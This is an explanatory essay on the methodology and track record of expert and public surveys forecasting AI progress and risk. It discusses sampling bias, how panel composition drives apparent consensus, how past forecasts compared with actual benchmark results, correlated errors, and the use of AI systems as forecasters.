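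Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply. They expected advanced AI sooner and gave higher estimates of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, so a fully representative sample would probably have been slightly more worried.

People who fear AI may have been more likely to answer the survey, so AI Impacts looked separately at participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the risk was 5%, the same as everyone else's. This is good evidence that people who were already very worried about AI did not produce the result, although it can't show what people who ignored the invitation think.

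The survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, so its results are more exposed to this problem. (AI Impacts runs a competing survey, but a response rate is easy to check.)

### A majority without a change of mind

Suppose 80% of researchers at AI companies and 30% of academics expect AI to do most office work by 2035. An organiser recruits 100 people from the two groups:

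| Company researchers | Academics | People who expect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 16 + 24 = 40 | Minority |
| 40 | 60 | 32 + 18 = 50 | Even split |
| 60 | 40 | 48 + 12 = 60 | Majority |
| 80 | 20 | 64 + 6 = 70 | Consensus, if the rule is 70% |

The rows differ only in who was invited. An organiser who ran the second panel one year and the fourth the next could report that experts had reached consensus, even though none of them had changed their mind.

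Pollsters correct for an unrepresentative sample by weighting. If a sample of American adults has too few people without degrees, pollsters give those people's answers more weight, because the census shows how many there should be. There is no census of AI experts, and no agreement on whether an economist or a lawyer who studies AI should count as one. Survey organisers can instead publish each group's results separately, so that readers can see how much the overall result depends on the mix of groups.

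### The same question to different groups

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 American adults and 1,334 of its own staff when AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The tasks ranged from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. Respondents had to judge what would be technically possible, whether or not any company would use it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter et al., 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

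The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly over how fast it would improve. With gaps this large, a panel's overall forecast depends heavily on who is on it. If Anthropic's staff made up 10% of a panel and other American adults the rest, 44% of the panel would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A majority would expect it once the staff made up just over a fifth.

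The two surveys differed slightly. The adults belonged to an online panel that anyone could join, and the pollster, Morning Consult, weighted their answers to match the population. The staff answered an internal poll, and Anthropic left their answers unweighted. The adults could also choose "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out of the percentages. Counting them would have lowered the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

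Public opinion also moved quickly. Morning Consult put the same questions to 7,613 adults in late September, and 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Respondents may have had different kinds of achievement in mind. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so one person might count a famous proof while another might expect something like a new drug.

Two groups can be given the same wording and still answer different questions. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030. A programmer and a nurse who agree completely about AI should answer this differently, because they do different work. The question about discoveries is a fairer comparison.

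Anthropic also fed each person's answers into an economic model. The median adult's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, and the median staff member's implied 17.1%. The staff figure is higher than the 15% a year in the "extreme" scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* Some of the economists who reviewed it thought that scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The respondents didn't forecast growth themselves and might have rejected the model's figure if they had seen it. The staff's answers are not the company's official forecast.

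In LEAP's eighth wave, from spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public what effect AI would have on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 57.5% predicted a positive effect, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public. Experts were more optimistic than the public on this question, but not on every question. Similar shares of experts (68.4%) and the public (66.7%) thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters.

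#### Dates for different milestones

The institute published LEAP's latest AGI forecasts in June 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

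Assuming AGI is eventually developed, the median year for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Without that assumption, the dates by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not are later. The experts' median chance that AGI is ever developed was 80%, so someone who held all their median views would put the chance at 40% by 2050 (80% of 50%) and 60% by 2065 (80% of 75%), reaching an even chance in the late 2050s.

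It would be easy to put these dates beside other well-known figures, but the questions are quite different:

| Figure | Milestone | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 91% and 39% by 2030 | AI could make a Nobel-level discovery | Share of people who expect it |
| 2050 and 2047 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals in all desk work at a reasonable cost | Median year, assuming it happens before 2100 |
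| 2030 and 2028 | AI completes software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with 80% success | Median year (experts, then superforecasters) |
| 2047 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI Impacts' combined forecast, from 2023 |

An Anthropic employee who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 doesn't necessarily disagree with an expert who expects AGI in 2050, because a system could make such a discovery and still be unreliable at bookkeeping. The researchers' and superforecasters' forecasts of 2047 match only by coincidence. The researchers made theirs more than two years earlier and included physical work, which the superforecasters' forecast doesn't cover.

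### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Some of the questions in the 2022 persuasion tournament now have answers. One was about AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, which happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

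One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were bad at their job. An event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 cases. It is more worrying if such surprises happen often and all in the same direction, which is what Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) found when it compared forecasts with roughly 18 months of progress. These are some of Todd's examples:

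| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| When AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was above most of the LEAP panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, again well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
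| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if you had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months, you would have done pretty well.

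Todd has a stake in this assessment. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing the companies' hype. He is also a member of the LEAP panel, so he was assessing his own work. He does report his failures, including the 7% chance he gave AI of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow.

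Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss and mostly compared medians and ranges with the latest figures, which is less rigorous than scoring every question each panel answered. Marking forecasts early creates a further bias. The best score on a test can only rise, so by October 2026 Todd could already show that a forecast for December was too low, but not yet that one was too high. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of the year may turn out to be too high. Still, this bias can't explain why AI beat some forecasts for the end of 2026 a full year early.

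Forecasts over a single year have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results at the end of the year. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called this "fairly close" to the result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which doubled the error.

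Forecasts depended heavily on when they were made. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, scored 24% on FrontierMath. That was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. People who answered afterward gave much higher figures.

Experts haven't always underestimated the pace of AI progress. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the predictions about 32 milestones in AI Impacts' first survey and judged them "just right" overall. One explanation for the underestimates is that progress sped up in 2024. Todd says that he and others couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one.

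He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score that rose from 2% to 4% keeps doubling, it will reach 32% after three more steps. Someone who expects it to gain two points each time, which is an easy mistake to make, will predict only 10%.

Forecasts about the economy have a different record. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and he thinks they were right. An older Open Philanthropy analysis of a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus similarly found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Bringing every AI forecast forward by a few years would therefore be too simple, since a model can pass a test long before companies reorganise to use it.

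### What this means for shared forecasts

Averaging many forecasts works because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares don't. Suppose each of *n* forecasters makes the same error *b*, plus an individual error with standard deviation *s* that is independent of everyone else's. The average squared error of the group's mean forecast is then:

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

Suppose forecasters underestimate a score by 20 points on average, and their errors vary independently around that average with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single forecaster then has an average squared error of 500, which is a root-mean-square error of about 22 points. Averaging the forecasts of 100 people reduces the average squared error only to 401, which is a root-mean-square error of about 20 points.

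In LEAP's spring survey, experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the longest software task that AI could complete by the end of 2026. Their medians were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. But AI had reached or nearly reached all three figures before the survey closed. The groups had all seen the same past results, so their forecasts were not independent evidence.

The same reasoning limits how much the recent failures prove. If one burst of progress raised scores on mathematics, programming and long software tasks together, a forecaster who did not foresee it would get all those questions wrong, so five failures might be little more evidence than one. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to establish how well calibrated its forecasters are. That applies even more to forecasts of extinction by 2100, since skill at predicting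 next year's test scores may not carry over.

Measuring forecast accuracy also does not directly test judgements about what matters or what should be done. When the OECD's experts called excessive concentration of power an important risk, they gave no date or probability that could later prove wrong. Two people who both predicted the Olympiad result correctly could still disagree about whether companies should release such models openly.

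Judgements about importance rest partly on forecasts. An expert who rated a risk 4 out of 10 because she thought the necessary technology was 30 years away has reason to reconsider if it arrives in three. If her rating stays at 4, she may have other reasons for it. Organisers could find out by asking experts what they had assumed about the speed of progress, but the OECD's survey largely left this out.

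### Are the reasons worth more than the numbers?

A defender of expert panels could accept all these failures but argue that nobody should have relied on the median, and that panels are useful because they collect reasons and show the range of informed opinion. Sarma and colleagues come close to this view when they write that structured disagreement matters more than consensus. They want decision-makers to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values.

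LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize Problems supports the reply. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one by 2040, and a quarter of the experts gave at least 81%. AI solved one 14 years before the deadline. An official who had read only the optimistic quarter's reasons would have been better prepared than one who had read only the median forecast.

Even uncertain guesses can correct a false belief. AI Impacts points out that people used to claim that nobody working in AI worried about it threatening humanity, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. AI Impacts' surveys show that the claim is false, whether or not the researchers' 5% estimate is accurate. AI Impacts also argues that governments can't avoid guessing, because a decision to regulate a technology or leave it alone depends on some view of what it will do.

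This defence changes who should be on a panel. Organisers need a representative sample to estimate the share of experts who hold a view, but to collect the arguments they need only one person who can make each argument well. For that purpose, a deliberately mixed group of 30 may be better than 3,000 people from the same conferences. A panel chosen for variety shouldn't report its percentages as if they described the whole field.

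But the defence has limits. A range can also miss the truth, as happened on FrontierMath, where even a forecaster more optimistic than most of the panel was more than 60 points too low. A minister also can't prepare for every possibility that somebody has a reason for, so she needs some idea of which are likely.

Sarma and colleagues suggest relying less on dates by deciding in advance what evidence would change the plan. Their examples include AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. A government that had agreed on such triggers could respond to fast progress even if its experts had expected slow progress.

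### Can AI forecasters help?

In October 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* cited a disagreement over when AI would match the best human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by November 2026, AI forecasters equalled or beat top humans on ordinary questions. The best AI forecasters are specialised systems built by start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

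Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the institute's summary of a survey about its forecasting benchmark left out important nuance. Good Judgment argues that humans and AI together do better than either alone. That may be right, but Good Judgment has an interest in saying so because it sells superforecasters' predictions, and AI has improved since.

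Officials often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, which is harder to forecast. Alexander reports that in a test the institute ran about a year earlier, AI systems were significantly worse at such conditional questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional forecast was. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still worse at this than top superforecasters but would gradually improve. The institute is working on a better test.

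Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead an official. Imagine that AI models turn out to be either very dangerous or fairly safe, with equal probability, and that governments are more likely to pass a safety law if they are dangerous:

| | Dangerous models | Safer models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of a serious accident with the law | 30% | 3% |
| Chance of a serious accident without it | 40% | 4% |

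The law cuts the risk by a quarter in both cases. But the law passes mostly in futures with dangerous models, so the overall chance of an accident is 24.6% if it passes and 11.2% if it doesn't. An official who asked only for these two conditional forecasts would conclude that the law more than doubles the risk.

To correct for this, a forecaster has to compare futures that are alike except for the law. With ten yes-or-no background factors, there are 1,024 combinations. No human panel would answer questions about all of them, but an AI system could. At least one company already tries something similar, although Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

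The institute is testing causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real country. The game is far simpler than the world, so a system that does well in it may still be poor at forecasting the effects of real policies. But the experiment could show how much less accurate a forecaster is on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

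AI forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one in September. Some of the experts Alexander consulted don't think this shows a special problem with forecasting AI. But if there is such a problem, adding AI forecasters to a human panel might reinforce a shared mistake, because both learn from much of the same published evidence.

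Nobody can yet check an AI forecaster's predictions about events decades away, however well it does on questions about next month. Organisers could still use it to look for inconsistencies by asking it the same long-range question in hundreds of wordings and formats, which would exhaust a human panel. They could also have it forecast the nearer events on which experts' long-range views depend, and score those forecasts within a year or two.
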